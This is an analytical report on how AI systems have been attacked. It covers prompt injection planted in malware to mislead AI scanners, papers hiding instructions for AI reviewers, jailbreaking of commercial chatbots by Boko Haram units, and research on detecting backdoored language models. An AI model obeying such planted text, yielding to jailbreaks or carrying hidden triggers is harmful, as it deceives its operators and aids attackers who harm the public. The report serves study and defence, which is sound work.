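Over the year, Google's account of attacks on AI shifted from companies copying models to criminals building malware for AI tools. This is good evidence that the methods changed, but it can't establish how often attacks occur, because Google sees only its own users and the victims who hire Mandiant, its incident-response business, and because it sells security products to companies that worry about such attacks. Police action may also affect the trend. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports that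 two alleged members of TeamPCP were arrested in Australia, but Google still expects imitators because the group has publicly released some of its malware.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Google forecast a significant rise in prompt injection against companies' AI systems in 2026, in a report introduced by Greenberg's *Preparing for Threats to Come* (2025). A few real cases had already come to light. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Academics, not criminals, wrote these papers, but they were trying to gain something by secretly instructing somebody else's AI system.

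In June 2025 the security company Check Point described prototype malware that contained an instruction for any AI model analysing the file to report it as harmless. None of the models that Check Point tested followed the instruction.

TeamPCP used its version in real operations. According to SiliconANGLE, some of its files carried text that was probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to process them and so miss their malicious code, a purpose Google infers from the text. This meets all three conditions for a hostile attack on AI: a live target, an attacker seeking gain, and a method that acts on the model's input. It's less clear whether it worked, since the press reports don't give the number of scanners it fooled. A company that also scans files with conventional software might have caught them anyway.

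UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, may have used the same trick. The Hacker News connects the trick to a report about the group. If the report is right, the attack is a small exception to the pattern Google described for 2025, though the target would be a security product built on a model, and the attack would have no lasting effect on the model.

DUSTMAKER's other AI feature, putting files in hidden folders that belong to AI coding assistants, is harder to classify. This is prompt injection if an assistant treats a file as instructions and follows them. But Infosecurity Magazine describes the folders as a good place to avoid detection, because developers expect clutter there. If the malware is only hiding files, it is attacking the computer's owner rather than the AI.

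Anthropic lists prompt injection of LiteLLM and OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals, alongside searching for leaked passwords and attacking unpatched machines. This suggests that some criminals now treat prompt injection as an ordinary method. Anthropic gives no number of cases, however, and the listing doesn't show how often the criminals succeed.

### The Binance theft

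In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element, and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

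The rest of the operation supports Segal. Sham interviews require patience and good English more than machine learning, and North Korean hackers have posed as recruiters for years. Google's February report describes one of their groups doing so to reach defence companies, and CERT-EU found another still making fake job offers in August.

The case's relevance to attacks on AI depends on what "hijacked" means. If the attackers fed the tool instructions that it mistook for legitimate ones, this was prompt injection by a state-backed group, and probably the most expensive attack on an AI system so far. If they logged in with a stolen password and told the tool what to do, the tool worked properly but was under an intruder's control. Either way, Binance had given the tool enough access to make it worth taking over. Google had warned of a similar risk in May, writing that intruders could use a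 company's internal AI tools to find and remove sensitive information.

The $6.3 billion also shouldn't be attributed entirely to the AI tool. The theft needed every step in the chain to work, and the attackers might have completed the AI-assisted step without the tool.

### How many ATLAS cases are real?

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident or an exercise. Of the 33 in the catalogue in September 2025, about ten were incidents. The rest were research or tests in which specialists played the attacker. The exact number of incidents depends on whether one counts the case of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company whose only known intruder was a security researcher.

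| Incident | What happened | What the intruder exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax system | Fraudsters showed a face check video instead of a live person | Learned behaviour |
| ID.me | A man in wigs used forged licences | Learned behaviour, marginally |
| Phishing detector | Phishers altered brand logos by hand | Learned behaviour |
| VirusTotal | Someone uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware program to a site that shares malware samples | Training data, probably |
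| Tay | Users taught a chatbot to be abusive | Training data |
| Clearview AI | A researcher got in through a misconfigured server | Ordinary software |
| PyTorch | An attacker published malware under the name of a component that this AI toolkit uses | Ordinary software |
| ShadowRay | Attackers broke into servers running Ray, a program for managing AI workloads | Ordinary software |
| LLMjacking | Thieves ran models with stolen credentials | Accounts |
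| Hugging Face | Models on a public repository ran malicious code when users loaded them | Ordinary software |

Half of the incidents involve something a model had learned or was learning, and the other half are conventional intrusions at organizations that use AI. None involves a calculated perturbation or a Trojan with a trigger. The VirusTotal incident comes closest to a technical poisoning attack, because someone used a program to generate the mutated copies. Security products learn from samples on the site, so the copies could have distorted what those products learned. But nobody has identified the uploader or established the purpose.

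The catalogue has grown considerably since then, so these proportions may have changed. They are also a poor measure of how common each attack is, because MITRE selects cases to illustrate different techniques. A thousand similar phishing pages would make one case study.

### Why attackers choose cheaper methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that this pattern reflects sensible choices by attackers. Most research on perturbation attacks assumes an opponent who uses mathematics to find the smallest change that will fool a model. Criminals who want a victim's password don't care whether the change is small. If a blurred logo gets their page past the filter, they gain nothing from a more elegant attack. The altered logos in the phishing detector's logs are one of the paper's examples.

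Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found no documented case in which adversarial examples made with gradients had caused harm in a production system. The cases above don't contradict this narrow finding, because the phishers and whoever put tyres on the bombers worked by hand.

The economic argument can be written as a formula:

cost per success = (set-up cost / number of successes) + (cost per try / chance that a try works)

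Suppose a phisher can alter a logo by hand in ten minutes, and one try in five gets past a filter. Each working page then takes 10 / 0.2 = 50 minutes. A gradient-based attack might take one minute per try and work four times in five, which averages 1.25 minutes per working page, but the phisher first has to spend 40 hours building a model that resembles the filter. With that time included, n working pages take 2,400 / n + 1.25 minutes each, so the gradient-based attack is faster once the phisher needs about 50 pages.

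These numbers are invented, but they show how the cheaper method depends on the number of pages a criminal needs. Working by hand is cheaper for ten pages, but the gradient attack could be cheaper for thousands, unless the filter's owner retrains it so often that the copy goes out of date before it has recovered its cost. The preference for cheap methods therefore depends on current prices and could change.

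The incidents reported in 2026 are a rough test of whether Apruzzese and colleagues are right. If they are, attackers should have used conventional intrusion, ordinary queries or plain text wherever those methods were enough.

| Incident | Attacker | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini extraction | Unnamed | More than 100,000 ordinary prompts |
| Claude extraction | Three Chinese companies, according to Anthropic | Ordinary prompts from fraudulent accounts |
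| LiteLLM compromise | TeamPCP | Malicious code in a popular package |
| Text aimed at AI scanners | TeamPCP | Written text |
| Model theft for extortion | Criminal gangs | Conventional intrusion |
| LLMjacking | Criminal gangs | Stolen credentials |
| Drone vision system | Russian state-linked group | Conventional intrusion |
| Binance | North Korea, according to the FBI | Sham interviews and a hijacked AI tool |

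As far as anyone has reported, the prediction holds in every row, even for the state-linked groups, which could afford to hire mathematicians. A lack of skill would explain why small-time criminals avoid gradient-based attacks, but not why an intelligence service does. The simpler method was good enough, at least for these operations.

This is not a very hard test, however. Most of these reports come from companies that investigate network intrusions, which would be unlikely to notice a sticker that made a camera miss something. Several of the attackers also wanted things that no perturbation could have given them, such as a copy of Gemini or a working cloud password. The best support for the argument comes from the few cases in which an attacker did need to get past a model: the phishing pages, the face checks and TeamPCP's text for AI scanners.

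TeamPCP already had a profitable method in March, yet within a few months it had added techniques that only make sense against AI tools. This also counts against a stronger version of the argument, that attackers will ignore the special weaknesses of AI as long as ordinary software is easy to break into. The new techniques took little effort because text is easy to write and the group was already inside its victims' systems. Attackers seem quite willing to exploit how a model behaves when they can do it in plain English.

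Gradient-based attacks can also be easy to carry out if someone else has written the software. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. It calculates small changes to a picture that teach a generator the wrong associations, so a model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might start drawing cats. The team counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. There is no documented damage to a commercial generator, so Nightshade does not contradict Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding, but it did put a gradient-based poisoning tool in the hands of many people with no training in machine learning.

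## Have terrorist groups attacked AI systems?

There is no well-documented case of a terrorist group using a perturbation attack or planting a Trojan. There are two weaker candidates. Someone spreading jihadist propaganda disguised a video to get it past Facebook's detection, and both main factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, trained members to get around chatbots' restrictions. Neither needed calculated perturbations or poisoned data, and it is debatable how much of this counts as attacking AI.

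### What studies of terrorism and AI cover

*Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 study by the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations had used AI directly. It quotes the UN team that monitors the Islamic State group and al-Qaida, which judged that neither had made "significant progress" in exploiting technology in late 2020. Most of the study therefore covers what terrorists might do, under five headings: cyberattacks, physical attacks, fundraising, propaganda, and other tactics such as surveillance. Under every heading, it treats AI as the attacker's tool rather than the target.

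A morphed passport photograph blends two people's faces so that either of them can travel on the same document. UNCCT and UNICRI classed this as a use of AI because AI produces the blend. It would also be an attack on AI, because the photograph has to fool face-recognition software as well as border guards, and a picture designed to get a wrong answer from a trained model is a perturbation attack. The two UN bodies described the method as a coming danger and gave no case of a terrorist group using it.

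*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, divides the subject in a similar way. It covers weapons and operations, propaganda, large language models, state-sponsored terrorism, and AI that acts on its own. It mentions another hypothetical case that could count as an attack on AI, in which terrorists 3D-print a model of someone's face to get through a security check.

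People who use a chatbot to help with a terrorist or extremist plot want the chatbot to work. ICCT's October 2026 paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven such plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It opens with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. The German broadcaster DW mentions a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025.

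ICCT's summary of known risks doesn't include attacks on models, but it does mention data centres and the heads of AI companies as possible new targets for people with grievances about AI. Bombing a data centre could stop an AI system from working, so it would be an attack on AI in the broadest sense. But it wouldn't be evidence that the bombers could deceive or corrupt a model.

The missing category is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because these researchers studied how terrorists exploit AI, and an attack on someone else's AI could easily fall outside that question. Still, they had good reason to include one if they knew of it. UNCCT and UNICRI wanted examples of terrorist innovation and had so few that they invented three groups to illustrate the danger. They also warn, citing the terrorism researcher Renske van der Veer, that consultants who sell security services may benefit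 from an alarming story. These incentives would make people more likely to publicise a real attack than to overlook it.

### Getting propaganda past automated moderation

Comiter predicted in 2019 that terrorist groups would be among the first to attack the filters that social networks use to remove banned material. That is plausible because the groups need an audience and the filters make it harder to reach one. The filters also handle a lot of material. According to UNCCT and UNICRI, Facebook removed more than 26 million pieces of content from groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaida over two years. On one day in 2020, Europol and 17 countries identified 1,906 links to terrorist material on 180 platforms and websites.

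In March 2019 a gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed the killings live on Facebook. The company took the video down several minutes later, but by then viewers around the world had seen the attack. A platform in that position has to recognise footage of a kind it has never seen, which usually takes a trained model or a person. It also has to stop people from uploading footage it has already banned, which it can do with a much simpler method.

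A checksum, the short code that reveals whether anyone has altered a file, is useless for this purpose because it changes completely when someone saves the video at a slightly lower quality. Platforms instead use perceptual hashing, which produces a code that stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. A basic version works as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
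2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a code of 64 digits.
4. Compare the code with that of a banned picture and count the positions where they differ. If the count is no higher than a set threshold, treat the pictures as the same.

For a video, the software repeats this for frames taken at regular intervals.

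Suppose the threshold is 10. A copy of a banned picture that someone has saved at lower quality might differ in 3 digits, so the platform blocks it. A more heavily edited copy might differ in 20 and get through. The platform could raise the threshold to 20, but then it would start to block innocent pictures. The table shows how quickly this happens if the codes of unrelated pictures are effectively random:

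| Differences allowed | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Average false matches for one innocent picture, against 10,000 banned ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 1 in 82,000 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1 in 540 | 18.5 |

Real pictures resemble one another more than random codes do, so the error rates would be higher. Practical systems use longer codes and better ways of describing a picture, which helps, but the trade-off remains. Once somebody finds an edited copy, the platform can add that copy's code to its list, but the uploader can then make another edit. Neither side needs machine learning to do this.

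Fooling this kind of filter doesn't count as attacking AI, because the software learned nothing from data. An engineer chose the grid, the average and the threshold, so someone who gets round the filter has found a gap in a fixed rule.

The answer changes if the filter is a trained model. Platforms also use classifiers that look for signs such as a group's flag in videos nobody has catalogued, and some newer fingerprinting systems compute their codes with a neural network. Someone who alters a video so that one of these models misses it has carried out a perturbation attack by hand, as the phishers did when they altered brand logos. The same edit might defeat both kinds of filter, and the uploader may not know or care which one it evaded. Whether the edit counts as an attack on AI therefore depends on which system would otherwise have caught the video, and usually only the platform can find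 that out.

UNCCT and UNICRI describe a case in which it is hard to tell whether the target was an AI system. Someone uploaded a 49-minute propaganda video to Facebook with a 30-second introduction from the news channel France 24 at the start, in an attempt to avoid detection. The introduction was only about 1 percent as long as the propaganda, so a system that compared frames from the whole video with a list of banned frames should have been almost unaffected. The trick makes more sense against something that judges a video by its opening, which could have been a trained classifier, a busy human reviewer, or a viewer who might otherwise have reported the video.

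Facebook could settle the question by running the video through its filters with and without the introduction. On the public evidence, this is a possible attack on AI, and probably the closest thing to what Comiter predicted. But he expected changes too small for a human viewer to notice, while this one was made with ordinary video editing and was obvious to anyone who watched for more than half a minute.

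Even an accurate count of the edited copies of a notorious video would show only how difficult the filter's task was, not how many people were trying to defeat it on a terrorist group's behalf. Some people re-upload such footage because they support the attacker, but others do so out of curiosity or horror. Some edits are also accidental, such as the border that appears when somebody films a screen.

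### Mannequins, face recognition and a flood of traffic

Islamic State has also experimented with deceiving sensors. A 2016 video, apparently made by the group in Syria, showed a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside to make observers think somebody was driving. Cook and colleagues overstate what their source, a UN study by UNCCT and UNICRI, reports. They write that videos also showed equipment for imitating body heat, but UNCCT and UNICRI say only that the group was believed to have planned this. Cook and colleagues also call the vehicles self-driving, whereas the UN study says the car was remote-controlled.

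A heated mannequin would not necessarily be an attack on AI, even if it worked. An infrared sensor can measure heat and show the result to a guard, with no trained model involved. If a model did interpret the image, the mannequin would be a physical perturbation much like the tyres on Russian bombers, and it would be just as unclear whom the attacker meant to deceive.

There is better evidence that the group's supporters have thought about the AI used against them. In March 2020 one of them shared a video about face recognition on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform popular with the group. It warned that the technology could identify people who covered their faces or blurred them in pictures, and so help the authorities foil plots. UNCCT and UNICRI think the video may have exaggerated what the software could do. The video is evidence that supporters were interested in face recognition and had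 a motive to evade it, but its warning that disguises fail doesn't show that they had a way to fool the software.

The group's hackers have attacked ordinary computer systems. Between late 2016 and early 2017 they are believed to have carried out their first successful denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic until it stops responding. They used a tool called "Caliphate Cannon", mainly against military, economic and educational targets. UNCCT and UNICRI compare the group's methods to those of "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run programs that other people wrote. A denial-of-service attack on an AI service would be a crude attack on AI, but there is no sign that any of these targets was an AI service. The attacks do make it less likely that the lack of attacks on AI is explained by the group having no wish to attack computers at all.

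### What former Boko Haram members described

The evidence on jailbreaks is much more substantial. In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* calls it the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation adopts AI. Earlier research relied mainly on what groups posted online, which drew attention to their propaganda.

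Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. They came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and its rival, Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

The former members named six AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with explosive devices, captured military equipment, battlefield tactics, the group's own security and reviews of failed attacks. One explained the appeal in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60,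 and said it had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

Both factions had set up dedicated AI units behind the front line. Each unit had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or to the unit, whose members consulted the AI systems and sent back advice. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria.

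Foreign operatives trained selected ISWAP commanders in repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, according to the interviewees. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander describes dozens of members gathered around a big screen while trainers they called "the white guys" explained the software. He said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models.

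Chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. The former members described these refusals as manageable, and one former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions". Users could also ask the external trainers for help. If these accounts are accurate, the factions adopted jailbreaking, teaching it, assigning staff to it and using it repeatedly to support real operations. The rest of the record on terrorist groups shows only interest or isolated trials.

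HSToday and ASIS International describe the study at length but mention no attempt by either faction to disguise anything to fool an AI camera, poison training data or tamper with a model. Some interviewees said they had used AI to build better armed drones, but that is also a use of AI rather than an attack on it.

### How far to trust the interviews

This kind of evidence is hard to get. In the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich explains that the interviews took a lot of trust-building even after her years on the case. She spoke to each person about twice on average, so she could return to unclear points. Members of two rival factions also independently described training and specialist units, which makes their accounts more credible because rivals would have little reason to agree on an invented story.

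But these accounts rely on memory, and former members may have exaggerated their group's sophistication or the role of foreigners. The 27 people were also those whom Juelich could reach and persuade to talk, so we can't tell from their accounts how common AI use was across the movement. Because access was restricted, a fighter who sent a question up the chain and received advice might know that the unit used a chatbot, but not what the chatbot had refused or how much of the advice came from a commander. The best witnesses are the people who typed the prompts or supervised those who did. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would have been in a better position to know.

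It adds that these people were last involved with the groups in 2024. Chow reports AI use as recently as mid-2025, so the evidence for 2025 presumably comes from other interviewees or from people who stayed in contact. ASIS International says most of the reported use dates from 2024, and notes that AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. The study is good evidence about the models of that period, but the models have changed several times since, and the study didn't test whether the same methods would work against current safeguards.

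The link to Islamic State is credible but less certain than some headlines suggest. ASIS International says the group's operatives delivered the training, Chow calls the trainers "likely members" of its network, and HSToday refers to outside jihadist contacts, some of them linked to Islamic State. JAS members said their training came through different jihadist contacts. Juelich also concludes that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of Islamic State, because the group shares technical skills across its branches. That inference is reasonable, but all the interviewees came from Boko Haram.

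The interviews also can't establish how much difference AI made. The study doesn't measure this and, according to HSToday, doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a sentence from the report that comes closer to such a claim. It describes coordinated drone attacks at several sites "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", where the enhancements are AI's contributions to tasks such as recruitment, procurement and communication. This is consistent with HSToday's account if the sentence means only that such an operation needs several improvements at once. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. A group that had just lost 60 of 200 fighters might have started sending smaller units without a chatbot's advice.

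An article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) calls the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa "emerging, with little sophistication". This doesn't necessarily contradict Juelich, whose findings show sophistication mainly in how the activity was organised, with trainers, budgets and rules about access. Asking a commercial chatbot for advice takes little technical skill, however carefully a group organises it.

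Uncertainty about battlefield results matters less for the narrower question of whether members got round the chatbots' restrictions, because trained users would have known when a model refused them and when it then helped. But an interviewee may have described any useful answer as a successful bypass, even one the model would have given to anybody. AI companies' account records would be a stronger check, because they could show what the users asked and what the models answered.

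### Is a jailbreak an attack on AI?

There is a good case for counting a jailbreak as an attack on an AI system. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and a successful jailbreak makes that training fail. NIST's taxonomy includes misuse among the goals of attackers against generative AI. Boko Haram's jailbreaks also meet the same three conditions for a hostile incident as TeamPCP's text for AI scanners. Both use ordinary language to make a model do something its operator trained or told it not to do, so it would be odd to count the text but not the jailbreaks.

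One reason to call it misuse is that a bomb-maker who consults a chatbot needs the right answer, since a mistake could kill him. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, by contrast, needs the car's model to get the sign wrong. The bomb-maker's victims are people outside the conversation. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user gets the same model as before, whereas a Trojan stays in the model and can affect everyone who uses it.

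Much of what the factions asked for also required no jailbreak. HSToday notes that some of it was general information or had both civilian and military uses. Asking an AI system for help with vehicle repair is not an attack on the system, even if the person asking is a terrorist.

The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about whether somebody defeated a safeguard and the second is about why they did it. The most accurate description is that Boko Haram attacked the models' restrictions to use the models as tools. Developers should treat that as an attack, since they have to repair the safeguard whatever the attacker's purpose. But it is little evidence that a group could carry out the other kinds of attack. The AI units needed accounts, patience and some coaching in how to word requests, and the reported training did not cover tampering with models or fooling cameras.

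Movements other than Boko Haram are also involved. ICCT cites research, including an article on the far right, on terrorist actors who exchange advice about jailbreaking. These exchanges are good evidence of interest and probably of some use, but they are weaker evidence of sustained use in operations than the Nigerian interviews are.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, gave AI models prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. According to ASIS International, the models refused only 57 percent of the time. ICCT reports that the organisation tested 27 models and that a third of them gave responses that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. The models did not necessarily give useful help with the 43 percent of prompts they did not refuse, since a model can answer a prompt without providing anything of practical value.

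In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported a similar exercise. According to Juelich, the office's investigators obtained workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid. This is more recent than the Boko Haram evidence, and it counts against the view that improved safeguards have solved the problem. But government investigators wrote the prompts, and a plan that looks viable to them may still be beyond a would-be attacker's means.

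Both tests measure how reliably models refuse dangerous requests, so neither is evidence that terrorists have attacked a model. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question when someone plainly asks it, that person hasn't bypassed any safeguard. A model that refuses less reliably is therefore more dangerous to the public, even though less of its misuse counts as an attack on AI. The reported interviews don't give the proportion of Boko Haram's requests that were refused, so it isn't possible to say how much of the factions' chatbot use involved jailbreaking rather than plain requests.

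## Could attacks be going unnoticed?

The lack of confirmed Trojan attacks, and of known perturbation attacks by terrorist groups, is weak evidence that none have occurred unless someone would have noticed such an attack and told the public. People would notice the same day if a false stop sign halted traffic, but a Trojan planted last year may not have done anything yet.

### Attacks that show and attacks that don't

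Whether an attack gets noticed depends more on the attacker's aim than on the technique. A poster that makes cars brake leaves witnesses, a physical object and perhaps camera footage. An attacker who wants a model to miss something leaves much less evidence. When a disguised propaganda video gets past a filter, the platform sees only another upload that passed. Researchers were able to study the phishers' altered logos because other parts of the detector had flagged the pages. Pages that fooled every part of the detector would probably have escaped the researchers too.

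Even a visible failure may look like an ordinary mistake. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes a scenario from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on detecting Trojans, in which a model tells soldiers from civilians but labels any soldier wearing a certain badge a civilian. An army whose model missed a few soldiers would have little reason to suspect sabotage, because such models miss people anyway.

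A Trojan that nobody has triggered doesn't produce even a suspicious mistake, so someone has to examine the model itself to find it.

### How well did TrojAI's detectors work?

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a long series of tests of whether Trojans in AI models can be detected. The programme trained 19,264 models for the tests and planted Trojans in about half. In each round, research teams received some labelled examples, built a detector and submitted it as sealed software. NIST then ran the software, without an internet connection, on models withheld from the teams.

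Most teams used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it usually has to learn from examples of clean and Trojaned models, and it works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model switch to a particular answer. It can produce a trigger that a person can inspect, but it needs much more computation and assumes the trigger is small and consistent.

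The main score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen Trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best trigger-inversion score in selected rounds, except in the last row, which covers all submitted detectors.

| Type of model | Round | Hidden test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
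| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
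| Language models | October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

The perfect score for language models in April 2024 is limited evidence that detectors work. The test had only 12 models, and their Trojans paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response and worked more than 95 percent of the time. Six months later, on a larger set of language models, no detector did much better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues also took four of the detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on language models whose Trojans worked less reliably. In the worst case, the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, scores typically fell by less than 0.05, so less reliable Trojans aren't always harder to find. But a less reliable Trojan can still be useful to an attacker if the model has many users, because the trigger then gets many chances to work.

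Clean models also made detection harder, because some learn accidental shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, that detectors can mistake for planted behaviour. Detectors tended to learn the quirks of the models in a particular round, which a real attacker would have no reason to reproduce.

The programme's search of public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Given how the detectors performed, this finding is fairly good evidence about the kinds of small model on which they work well, but weak evidence about large language models. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of hidden triggers in the wild as "a guarantee of safety".

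They recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. No single safeguard is enough, so organisations should also check where their data and models came from, filter inputs while a model is running and watch for odd behaviour. Even after finding a Trojan and repairing the model, nobody can yet be certain that it is clean. The programme didn't cover speech models, advanced reasoning models, AI agents or the largest language models, so its scores don't necessarily apply to today's leading systems.

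### Newer work on language models

Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner for language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it partly on the finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. As Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally frame a conversation. This makes the model leak fragments of its training data, and poisoned examples leak especially often.
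2. It picks out suspicious strings from those fragments.
3. It feeds the strings back to the model and ranks them by how much they act like triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.

The scanner doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger either, because part of it may be enough to activate the Trojan.

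According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the Trojans in this test made them produce fixed responses.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have about an even chance of getting all 13 right (0.95¹³ = 0.51). Suppose someone ran such a scanner on 100,000 public models, 100 of which contained Trojans. It would find about 88 of the Trojans but also raise nearly 5,000 false alarms that someone would have to investigate.

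The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot. Microsoft says it works less well on Trojans that produce varied responses, such as insecure code.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested ways to find a backdoor's trigger when the defender has the model's parameters and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method simply added each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to some 150 prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 setups.

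However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An investigator without that help could test every word fragment in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 fragments already make 576 million two-part phrases. Some triggers were also hard to pick out because many other words had the same effect. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random candidates changed the label. Gradient-based searches never found the real trigger and turned up general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

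One type of Trojan in the collection had no trigger word. The model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and otherwise behaved normally. An investigator who didn't already suspect that Musk was the target wouldn't discover this by searching a word list.

An investigator might still find the general subject of a trigger without its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Its suggested prompts didn't activate the Trojan, but they would have narrowed an investigator's search. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the meaning of a trigger from the known behaviour it causes. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

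A Trojan may be easier to detect while it is active. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activity whether a Trojan was active. For half of the Trojans, the best classifier scored above 0.99. These classifiers learned from examples of the trigger, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which similar classifiers scored above 0.99 without such examples. This kind of monitor wouldn't find a dormant Trojan, but it could alert an operator the first time an attacker used the trigger.

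### Who would report an attack?

AI companies are in the best position to notice attacks on their models because they hold the logs and the parameters. Outside researchers can also tell them about weaknesses, but many companies make this difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36 percent of 264 AI vendors had no channel for such reports, and only 18 percent explicitly addressed AI security in their policies. Policies that covered AI usually accepted reports of adversarial examples (80 percent) and prompt injection (71 percent), but rarely jailbreaks (27 percent). These policies govern outsiders' reports to a company and don't ensure that the company tells the public about an attack.

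Victims of attacks have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could worry customers, lead to lawsuits and inspire imitators. Security firms have an incentive to publicize attacks because they sell protection against them, so published cases probably overrepresent the kinds of attack these firms look for. Some insider cases do become public. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code.

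MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, launched in September 2024, gives companies a more private way to report. Trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymised data about real incidents, according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024). Anonymity should make companies more willing to contribute, but it also means the scheme could hold a record of an attack the public has never heard of.

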